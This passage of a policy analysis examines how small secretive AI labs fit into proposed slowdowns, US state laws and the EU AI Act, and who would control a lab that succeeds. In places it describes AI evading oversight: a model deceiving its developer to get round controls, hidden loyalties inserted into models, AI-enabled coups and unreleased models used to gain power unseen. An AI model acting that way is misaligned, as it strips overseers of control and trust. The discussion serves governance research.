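The result about extra teams is more believable than any of the percentages. When rivals know that a new lab has a serious chance of winning, they have more reason to cut corners. So a small lab improves safety overall only if its caution outweighs the haste it causes in its rivals.

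### Small labs in a coordinated slowdown

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps to slow frontier AI development. Developers would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included China. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to the first step.

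In November Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model, a developer could not use it to improve future models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which exempts safety research.

If a small lab joined such an agreement, outsiders could check its claims for the first time. But SSI would risk a lot by joining, because its secret research is its main asset. Even five evaluators would equal a tenth of its staff, and each might reveal its idea.

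The agreement might also hardly affect a small lab. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country or group of countries build AIs above a specified level of capability. That would apply to a lab of any size, but someone would have to measure the capability of models the lab had never released. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's remark that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. An agreement to withhold capabilities would change nothing at SSI, which already withholds everything.

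According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has suggested another measure: a model's perplexity after pretraining, or how badly it predicts text. This measure might work for companies that train language models in similar ways, but it could miss a breakthrough at Ineffable Intelligence, whose systems are meant to learn by trial and error.

If the rules covered only the frontier, small labs could use the waiting periods to catch up. A lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute was about ten months behind in the earlier calculation. Three 90-day waits would close nearly all of that gap if the leaders made no progress during them, but the leaders would keep working with people and older models, so the small lab would gain much less. Amodei has also called for measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He was mainly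 concerned about China, but such measures would also stop small labs elsewhere from using distillation as a cheap way to keep up.

Critics suspect that the leading companies would use a slowdown to protect themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for the race to slow while his own company was winning it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained that incumbents would write rules only they could afford to follow, Freedom Bunker reports. Amodei has previously argued for sparing smaller companies that are not at the frontier, according to Lawfare. That would address Le Pogam's complaint for most start-ups, but not for a lab that reaches the frontier with fifty people. Exempting that lab would defeat the purpose of the slowdown.

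Governments may not agree to any of this. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Small labs could ignore a voluntary agreement among the largest American companies.

The danger of that depends on how much a lab can gain by cutting safety. In the race model with µ equal to 1, if all the large firms agree to take full precautions, none of them can score above zero. A lab with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.5 would then score 0.1 and be certain to win, with an even chance of disaster. If µ is 10, a leader with a capability of 9 still scores 8 with full precautions, while a lab with a tenth of that capability scores only 0.9 even if it takes none. A small lab with ordinary methods is probably closer to the second case and would gain little by cutting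 safety, but one that had found a much better method could be in the first.

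## Which developers the law reaches

A small lab can decline to join a voluntary slowdown, but it must obey any law that applies to it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union's AI Act covers the most powerful general-purpose models. The three state laws impose their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A lab like SSI could therefore train a model as powerful as Anthropic's and have very few duties under those laws, as long as it had no sales.

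### How a law can pick out developers

Lawmakers usually want strict rules for a few developers and light rules for the rest, so they need a threshold. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three scholars for advice on AI policy in 2024, and the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sorts the possible thresholds into four kinds. They can be based on the developer's size of staff or revenue, the compute used to train the model, what the model can do in tests, or how widely people use it.

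By headcount, a lab of fifty people is a small business whatever it builds. American workplace rules, for example, partly exempt firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury records. Bommasani and colleagues warned that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might all look small by headcount. Anthropic has since grown a great deal, but Discovery Loop has 43 people and runs thousands of automated experiments, so headcount is probably a worse guide to a lab's power than it was in 2025.

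A revenue test is easier to defend, since a firm with large sales can afford lawyers and safety staff. But the previous year's revenue can badly understate a developer's current activity. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Under a $500 million test based on the previous year's revenue, it would have counted as small throughout 2025.

A threshold based on training compute can cover a lab however few staff or sales it has, and the lab can estimate its compute before training starts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that governments can monitor compute, because frontier training needs huge data centres and chips from very few suppliers. But compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do. By Epoch AI's estimate, for example, DeepSeek's R1 used too little training compute to reach the threshold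 in any of the four laws. Bommasani and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter. Some definitions have also set a minimum model size, which creates another gap by excluding smaller models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters (quoted in LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*).

A legal test based on users can't cover an unreleased model. One based on dangerous abilities could, but only after the model is trained, and only if the lab evaluates it honestly or lets an outsider do so.

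### Three state laws with the same revenue test

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A foundation model is one that learns from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with any company that controls it or that it controls, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

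A small lab can afford enough computing to cross California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Reflection AI used 10,500 chips for four weeks on one stage of Beam's training. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, that stage took about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the same chips would cross the threshold in about sixteen weeks. At an illustrative price of $4 per chip-hour, those sixteen weeks would cost about $110 million, and SSI has raised more than seventy times that amount.

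New York at first chose a test that would have covered such a lab. The New York State Senate's original text of the RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model costing more than $5 million in compute and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models, regardless of revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers change it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced the compute-based test with California's $500 million revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to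 $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California also first considered a test based on what a developer spends. Its earlier bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Both states eventually based their tests on a developer's revenue instead.

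Illinois copied the revenue test and became the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party*, 2026). The requirements for whistleblower protection and a disclosure statement start in January 2027, and those for the safety framework and audit start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because frontier developers will offer their models in all three states. That reasoning holds for Anthropic but not for a lab that doesn't offer its model to anyone.

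### Internal use and accidents

Under all three laws, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. Sharing it with an outsider mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. SSI could therefore let Nvidia's engineers test a model, and use the model in its own research for years, without deploying it.

The laws regulate how large developers use their own models internally, but exempt frontier developers below the revenue threshold from these rules. Large developers must publish a framework that covers the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. They must also review the risks before using a model extensively themselves, and send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

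It does have to report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. But the definition is narrow. It covers four events:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and a person dies or is injured
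- the model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely

"Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. If a foreign government stole SSI's weights and nobody was hurt, SSI would probably not have to tell the state. The July attack on Hugging Face also injured nobody, but it is a harder case because a duty to report would depend mainly on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much danger any such deception showed.

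The penalties leave a larger gap. California's civil penalty applies to *a large frontier developer* that fails to report an incident, and New York and Illinois use the same wording. A smaller frontier developer must also report incidents but faces no penalty under these clauses if it doesn't. State attorneys general might try to use general laws against unlawful business conduct, but the AI laws don't settle whether they can.

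California's whistleblower rule has more force against a small lab, because an employee can sue over retaliation whatever the lab's revenue. However, the rule covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. In a lab of fifty, that could mean most of the researchers or only one or two. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

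### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Regulators can also weigh other evidence, such as test results or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert them to a risky model that falls below these thresholds, as Bommasani and colleagues explain. A company whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with no revenue can still be fined.

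These duties apply only once a developer places its model on the EU market. The Act exempts research and development before that point. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, adds that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A lab that uses its model only for research probably has none of these duties. It is less clear whether they cover an unreleased model that the lab uses to build a second one it intends to sell in Europe.

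The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Those rules are separate from the rules for powerful models.

### Two developers with the same model

Suppose two independent developers in California each train the same foundation model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Developer A has fifty staff and no revenue, and uses the model only for its own research. Developer B has had $10 billion in annual revenue for several years and sells the model throughout the United States and Europe. The table shows their duties in January 2028, when all the Illinois rules will have taken effect, assuming the laws don't change before then.

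The New York entries follow the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The finer details for Illinois come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version Pritzker signed.

| Law | Developer A: no revenue, internal use | Developer B: $10 billion in revenue, sells the model | Where the text is unclear |
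|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Report critical incidents within 15 days; make no misleading claims about catastrophic risk; protect safety staff who raise concerns | A's duties, plus a published safety framework, a report with each release, summaries of internal risks and an anonymous channel for staff; up to $1 million per violation | What happens to A if it fails to report |
| New York, RAISE Act | If the law applies: report incidents within 72 hours; make no misleading claims | A's duties, plus a framework, release reports, internal-risk summaries, a statement naming major owners every two years and a share of the regulator's costs; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Whether one employee using the model from New York means that it is "operating" there |
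| Illinois, SB 315 | Report incidents within 72 hours; make no misleading claims; protect safety staff | Much the same as New York, plus an anonymous channel for staff, a yearly ownership statement and a yearly independent audit | Whether the general duties reach a lab with no connection to Illinois |
| EU AI Act | Probably nothing | Technical documents, a copyright policy, notice to the European Commission, evaluation, risk reduction, security and incident reports; up to 3 per cent of turnover | When internal use becomes essential to a product |

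The New York and Illinois laws also share a drafting problem. Both require an ownership statement only from large frontier developers, but they set a fine of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without one. Neither law defines a large frontier *model*. A regulator could try to apply the fine to Developer A, although the rest of the section suggests lawmakers meant only large developers.

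The state penalties are unlikely to frighten Developer B. It earns more than $1 million in an hour.

Releasing the model would add little to Developer A's duties under state law. In all three states it would have to publish a short report with its website, contact details, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. It would not have to publish a risk assessment, because only large developers must do that. If A released the model in March 2028 and took in $10 billion by December, it would become a large developer in January 2029. A successful straight shot would therefore let A sell a superintelligence under the lightest version of the state rules for up to a year before the full duties began. In Europe, A would face nearly the same duties as B from the first day.

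A developer with an unusual technical approach might escape even the basic duties. Ineffable Intelligence, for example, intends to build systems that learn by trial and error. A lawyer could argue that such systems aren't foundation models under the state laws, however much compute they use, because they don't learn from "a broad data set".

### Federal law and the White House accord

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Congress had not passed such a law by July 2026, when Pritzker complained that it had been unwilling to, the Springfield Business Journal reported. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. So the state laws appear to stand for now.

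*The FRONTIER Act*, a bill in Congress from Rep. Trahan's office, borrows much of SB 53's wording. Unlike SB 53, it defines a foundation model as one "made available or used" in interstate commerce. This could matter to a secretive lab, because "used" might cover a model that never leaves the company.

The main federal step since July has been a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence", signed on 29 September by Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps* (2026) reports that nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft and Amazon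 did not sign, and neither did SSI, Thinking Machines, Reflection or any other neolab.

The accord is voluntary, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks still were too. The accord's most demanding commitments apply to companies that the state laws already cover. SSI could adopt the same measures without signing, although one of them, a board committee, might not suit a company with fifty employees.

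### The case for exempting small firms

California's legislators said in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Compliance, like security, takes a larger share of a small lab's resources. If writing the framework, assessing risks and dealing with regulators took five full-time employees, that would be 10 per cent of SSI's staff and 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's. Heavy legal requirements might also discourage new competitors and leave AI to companies that are already rich.

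This is a good argument for exempting a start-up that adapts somebody else's model, but that start-up is already exempt if its model doesn't cross the compute threshold. The revenue test matters only for developers that have crossed that threshold. Such a developer has probably spent around $100 million on computing and could afford five more salaries. Belfield similarly argues that a developer's ability to cope with regulation tends to rise with its compute.

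Belfield also assumed that frontier training runs would soon cost billions of dollars, more than any start-up could pay, so rules based on compute would apply only to the technology giants and their partners. Investors have since given several start-ups billions, while the American threshold has stayed at 10²⁶. In 2024 a small company at the frontier seemed almost a contradiction, but SSI and its investors are now trying to create one.

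The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk, which might require another law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* repeats the instruction that "large frontier developer" should apply to well-resourced developers. A lab with $8 billion is well resourced by any ordinary standard, so the department would have good grounds to recommend a second test, though only the legislature could adopt it.

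### Regulating the company, and a test of research spending

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI instead of each model above a compute threshold. Banks and insurers are already regulated this way, because the danger comes from how the whole firm behaves and not from a single loan or policy. An AI company can likewise do harm without releasing a model, through poor security, careless experiments or secret use of the model. Compute thresholds also become outdated as methods change. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could select companies by how much they spend on AI research and development.

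Bommasani and colleagues seem to disagree, since they advise against general tests of company size. They worry that such tests would miss small but influential developers, such as DeepSeek, and catch huge firms in other industries that are only trying AI out. But they object to customary measures such as headcount. A test based on spending on AI research would be specific to the industry, so it would avoid catching many of those huge firms.

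The state laws already mix the two approaches. They use compute to identify which models they cover and revenue to identify which companies, and many of the resulting duties apply to the company as a whole. A legislature could keep this structure but define a large developer as one with either $500 million in revenue or a certain amount of research spending. Developer A would then need a safety framework and would have to send summaries of any assessments of internal risks to the state, even though it had released nothing.

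The number of neolabs covered would depend on the spending threshold. A threshold of $1 billion a year would probably cover SSI, whose funding comes to $2.7 billion a year if spread over three years, and Reflection, whose lease alone costs $1.8 billion a year. Thinking Machines could spend about $700 million a year from the money it has already raised, and Discovery Loop, Ineffable and AMI Labs could each spend between about $340 million and $400 million. A threshold of $300 million might cover all six, if they also trained models above 10²⁶ operations. These are guesses from fundraising totals, and the labs may spend faster or slower.

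The wording of a spending threshold would matter as much as its size. New York's original bill counted money spent on "training frontier models". If a regulator counted only final training runs, a lab that spent $500 million on research compute would have between $50 million and $115 million counted, on Denain and Wu's figures, and might or might not exceed a $100 million threshold. A law that counted all experiments would be much harder to avoid. It would also need a rule for chips that an investor supplies cheaply. SB 1047 dealt with a similar problem by valuing compute at average market prices.

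This threshold would be harder to enforce than one based on revenue. SSI publishes no accounts, so the state would have to trust its declaration or get records from its suppliers. Bommasani and colleagues note that an earlier New York AI law let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and few complied. Records from cloud and chip companies could help the state check a lab's declaration, because a lab can hide its research more easily than its purchase of several hundred million dollars' worth of computing.

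A spending test would therefore close most of the gap for a lab like SSI, which needs a large computer to test its idea. It would not cover a lab that made the kind of breakthrough Byrnes expects, in which a few people find a method that needs very little compute, because that lab would stay below both the compute and spending thresholds. To cover it, a law would have to apply based on what the system can do, and somebody outside the lab would have to know that the system existed.

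## Who controls a developer that succeeds

If a lab of fifty people built transformative AI without outsiders knowing, the people inside would decide how to use it, which could mean all fifty or only the founder. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the people who build a system from those who control whether, how and when it is built. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or plant operators. Its scientists answered to the US military, which answered to the government and ultimately to American voters, who were then about a tenth of the world's adults.

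A lab's headcount is a poor guide to how many people control it. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, but four of its founders can decide most shareholder votes. SSI has not said publicly who sits on its board or what voting rights its shares carry.

### Secrecy and outside monitoring

Bostrom thought building the first superintelligence might take an enormous research programme or only a few people. He argued that a small group is more likely to make the last breakthrough if the system depends on a few basic principles and most earlier progress is public.

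He expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to runaway self-improvement, but they would have to notice it first. An intelligence agency can follow a few well-funded projects quite easily. Finding every small one would be much harder, because in 2014 an AI researcher needed only a personal computer. A secret project could also pass as ordinary software development, and only skilled people reading its code could tell what it was for.

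SSI is easier to find than the projects Bostrom had in mind, because it needs a large computer, which Nvidia has announced it will supply. Officials could estimate SSI's compute from its chips, but to learn whether its method works, someone would have to examine the research or test the model.

SSI's investors have more influence than other outsiders because they can refuse to fund another round. That influence lasts only while SSI needs money. If SSI reached its goal with the money it already had, Nvidia, one of those investors, would have only the rights in its contract. Unlike the generals who ran the Manhattan Project, Nvidia answers to its shareholders rather than to an elected government.

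### How much power the first developer would have

Who controls the first developer matters less if others catch up quickly. Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies, including the atomic bomb and the satellite, and found that the leading country was between one month and five years ahead of the next. Even a short lead could be decisive if progress speeds up. In one of his examples, a project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to AI that drives most of its own improvement, then three more to reach superintelligence. When the leader finished, a rival six months behind would still be three months away from AI that drives most of its own improvement.

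Christiano doubted that a private company would get that far ahead. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he defended an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. When another commenter objected that a project might need to overpower only the main armies, which are a small part of the world economy, Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing everyone else's.

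Christiano's estimate also suggests a disadvantage of growing first. If the productivity gain needed for dominance shrinks in proportion to a firm's budget, SSI would need to become about 3,700 times as productive, assuming it spends $2.7 billion a year. Anthropic, whose costs were running at about $70 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, would need to become only about 140 times as productive. These figures are very crude and ignore the growth of the world economy since 2014, but a large firm clearly starts closer to dominance.

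### Why a small group is worrying

People who seize power illegally have usually needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey orders and officials have to keep the government running, and either group can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need. They worry about three situations in particular:

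- AI systems replace people in important institutions and are loyal only to the institution's leader.
- Someone gives a widely used system a hidden loyalty.
- A few people have powerful AI that nobody else can use.

A successful straight shot would produce the third situation at least until SSI released its system, even if nobody at SSI wanted power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train their models to refuse to help with a coup, let independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with several parties so that no small group has sole access. SSI would find it hard to accept audits or share capabilities while it depends on keeping its idea secret.

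Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company could automate its research with unreleased models and gain great power before anyone outside noticed. Their proposed safeguards include written rules about who may use an internal model and for what, an internal oversight board, and confidential reports to government. In a lab of fifty, the board's members would be overseeing people they work with every day.

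A small lab also has fewer people who might report wrongdoing. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 2 per cent chance of telling an outsider. If five people know, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of them speaks. If fifty know, the chance is 64 per cent, and with 500 it is almost certain. The chance depends on how many people know, so a large firm can reduce it to 33 per cent by confining a sensitive project to twenty trusted staff. If SSI keeps everyone working on the same problem, more people there might know about a serious abuse than at Anthropic. But colleagues in a small lab may be close friends and hold valuable shares, which may make them less willing to speak.

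### Whether a small group keeps its promises better

The people at SSI joined because they agreed with its single aim, and nobody there has a sales target. When Meta tried to buy SSI, Sutskever refused, although a sale would presumably have made him and his staff very rich. A company with thousands of employees and many investors has more people who would gain from weakening a costly promise. OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns as it grew, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

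This is a reasonable argument for choosing people carefully and keeping control with those who care about the mission. It is a weaker argument for trusting SSI, because SSI has not yet had a powerful system to sell or misuse. When a few people control a company, the plan can also change because one of them changes his mind. Sutskever has already become less sure about going straight for superintelligence. His reasons were good, but nobody outside SSI had a say.

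### What OpenAI's staff did in November 2023

OpenAI's original structure gave a non-profit board full control, so that the directors could put humanity's interests ahead of investors'. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. No shareholder could veto the decision. But more than 700 of about 770 employees soon signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, also signed. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

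Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of some of the employees' shares to investors, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The employees might have backed him even without money at stake, because many admired him and the board had barely explained itself. Whatever their reasons, they showed that a board can't easily use its legal power to dismiss a chief executive if the staff will leave with him.

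A large workforce can therefore protect a chief executive from the people whose job is to restrain him. But former employees have also made OpenAI more accountable. In May 2024 journalists revealed that the company had threatened to take back departing employees' vested shares unless they promised never to criticise it. OpenAI abandoned the practice within days.

Another check came from OpenAI's history as a charity. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. When it restructured that October, the non-profit kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and the non-profit's safety committee could stop a release. However, the non-profit's board and the company's board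 had almost the same members, which makes it less likely that one will restrain the other.

OpenAI would have had to deal with those officials even if it had stayed small. A neolab that starts as an ordinary company avoids this kind of supervision however large it becomes.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic tried to solve the same problem with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic describes them in its prospectus as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trust is meant to have five trustees. The trustees elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

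The listing also gave Anthropic's seven founders a special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, and a majority of them decides how to use it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. The founders together own only about 9 per cent of the company, counting all share options, based on shareholdings listed by Financial Express.

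The table draws on these sources, on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and on thezvi's reading of the prospectus.

| Group | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | Decide most shareholder votes, including the election of three directors | Cannot choose the trust's four directors by themselves |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove four directors | Cannot dismiss the chief executive directly; founders and employees together can overrule it |
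| Other employees | Vote on a few special matters | The special shares carry no ordinary votes |
| Holders of ordinary voting shares | Cast the remaining 49.9 per cent of votes | Cannot outvote the founders |
| Amazon and Google | Supply compute and resell Claude | Their special shares carry no ordinary votes |

The trust's majority has not always been secure in practice. In early October, loops (2026) explained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four seats was vacant and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. He would therefore have decided any matter on which the trust's three directors disagreed with the other three. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check how the trustees might lose their powers.

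If thezvi is right that founders and employees can overrule the trust together, Anthropic has given them a legal way to do roughly what OpenAI's staff did by threatening to leave. That could save the company from a foolish board, but it also makes the trust weakest when the founders and staff agree with each other and the trustees think they are making a dangerous mistake.

### What a stock-market listing changes

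Going public has made Anthropic much easier to examine. It now has to publish audited accounts and describe its main risks, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. SSI has no similar obligations to the public. But this information gives outsiders little power over Anthropic's decisions.

Anthropic told investors that its structure could make it harder for shareholders to remove directors or force an unwanted merger, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. That protects the founders equally from investors who want them to hurry and investors who want more caution. The Straits Times compares Anthropic to Meta, which for years resisted shareholders' attempts to raise policy issues, including children's safety. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over harm to children.

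Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq also exempts Anthropic from some of its usual rules. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. A separate safety and risk committee consists of two directors whom the trust elected. Once most of the founders have gone and their special share has expired, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so no one will be able to replace the whole board in a single election.

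Anthropic's listing may make its employees more independent. OpenAI's staff in 2023 were waiting for a private sale that depended on the company's survival. Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal, and most of the other restrictions end within 180 days. After that, employees can resign in protest and keep the money. But those who keep their shares will lose money if they report something that makes the price fall.

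Customers are another check, since they can move to a competitor. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that a company's private decisions most threaten people's rights when four conditions hold: its service is important, the service is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them effectively reviewed. Growth makes the first two more likely. A secretive lab already meets the third, and would probably meet all four soon after releasing a superintelligence that nobody else could match. A large firm's customers would also lose much of their influence if the firm came to value its best model more for internal research than for sales.

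### When agents replace the staff

Employees can restrain a company only if it needs them. Suppose a firm of 5,000 automates 99 per cent of its employees' work, so that fifty people could keep it running. If 90 per cent of the staff walked out, 500 would remain, ten times as many as the firm needed. The chief executive could ignore a protest on the scale of OpenAI's, as long as enough of the right people stayed.

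The company's actions would also be visible to fewer people. Bostrom noted in 2014 that an AI system would have no disgruntled employees for rivals to bribe or recruit, and that this would make long-term secret plans easier. At Anthropic, people still supervise the research that Claude leads. As that supervision shrinks, a large developer will lose one of its clearest advantages over a small one.

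Agents could take over part of the employees' role if they refused illegal orders and reported them to someone outside the chain of command. But the people giving the orders might also control the agents' training, and could remove the refusals. For the safeguard to work, changes to the most powerful models would need approval from several people who don't all report to the same executive, and outside auditors would need records of those changes. A firm with an independent board could set this up more easily than SSI could, but would have to do so while employees still had enough influence to insist on it.

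### Government takeover and a single project

A government might take control of a successful developer before its founders, trustees or employees had settled who controls it. SSI would be easy to take over once officials knew about it, since they would need the cooperation of only a few people and the company that supplies its computers. Anthropic would be harder to take over, because doing so would disrupt thousands of customers and its owners could afford a long fight in court. But officials already know where Anthropic is and roughly what it can do.

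Governments can also pressure a developer without owning it. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon earlier in 2026 over agreements on military use. The founders' 50.1 per cent lets them outvote a hostile shareholder, but it does not protect against a law or an emergency order.

Public ownership would in principle make the developer answer to voters, as the Manhattan Project did. In practice a president or a few officials might direct it in secret, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about heads of government as well as company executives. In the earlier *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed merging all Western development into one project, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. Competing companies can expose and resist one another, although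 competition also gives them reasons to hurry.

A merger could instead be voluntary. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it. According to the charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI would have to judge for itself when a rival had reached that point, and a secretive lab like SSI could be close without OpenAI knowing.

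Countries could also build AI together. Bostrom points to the International Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider, but the partners in those projects mainly wanted to share costs, and neither project would have let one country dominate the others. The United States worked on the atomic bomb with Britain and Canada but hid it from the Soviet Union, which was also an ally at the time. Partners in a joint AI project would be similarly suspicious of each other, because any of them could copy the shared research and continue in secret. A small lab with one valuable idea would have particular reason to stay out, since it could not take the idea back if the partnership failed.
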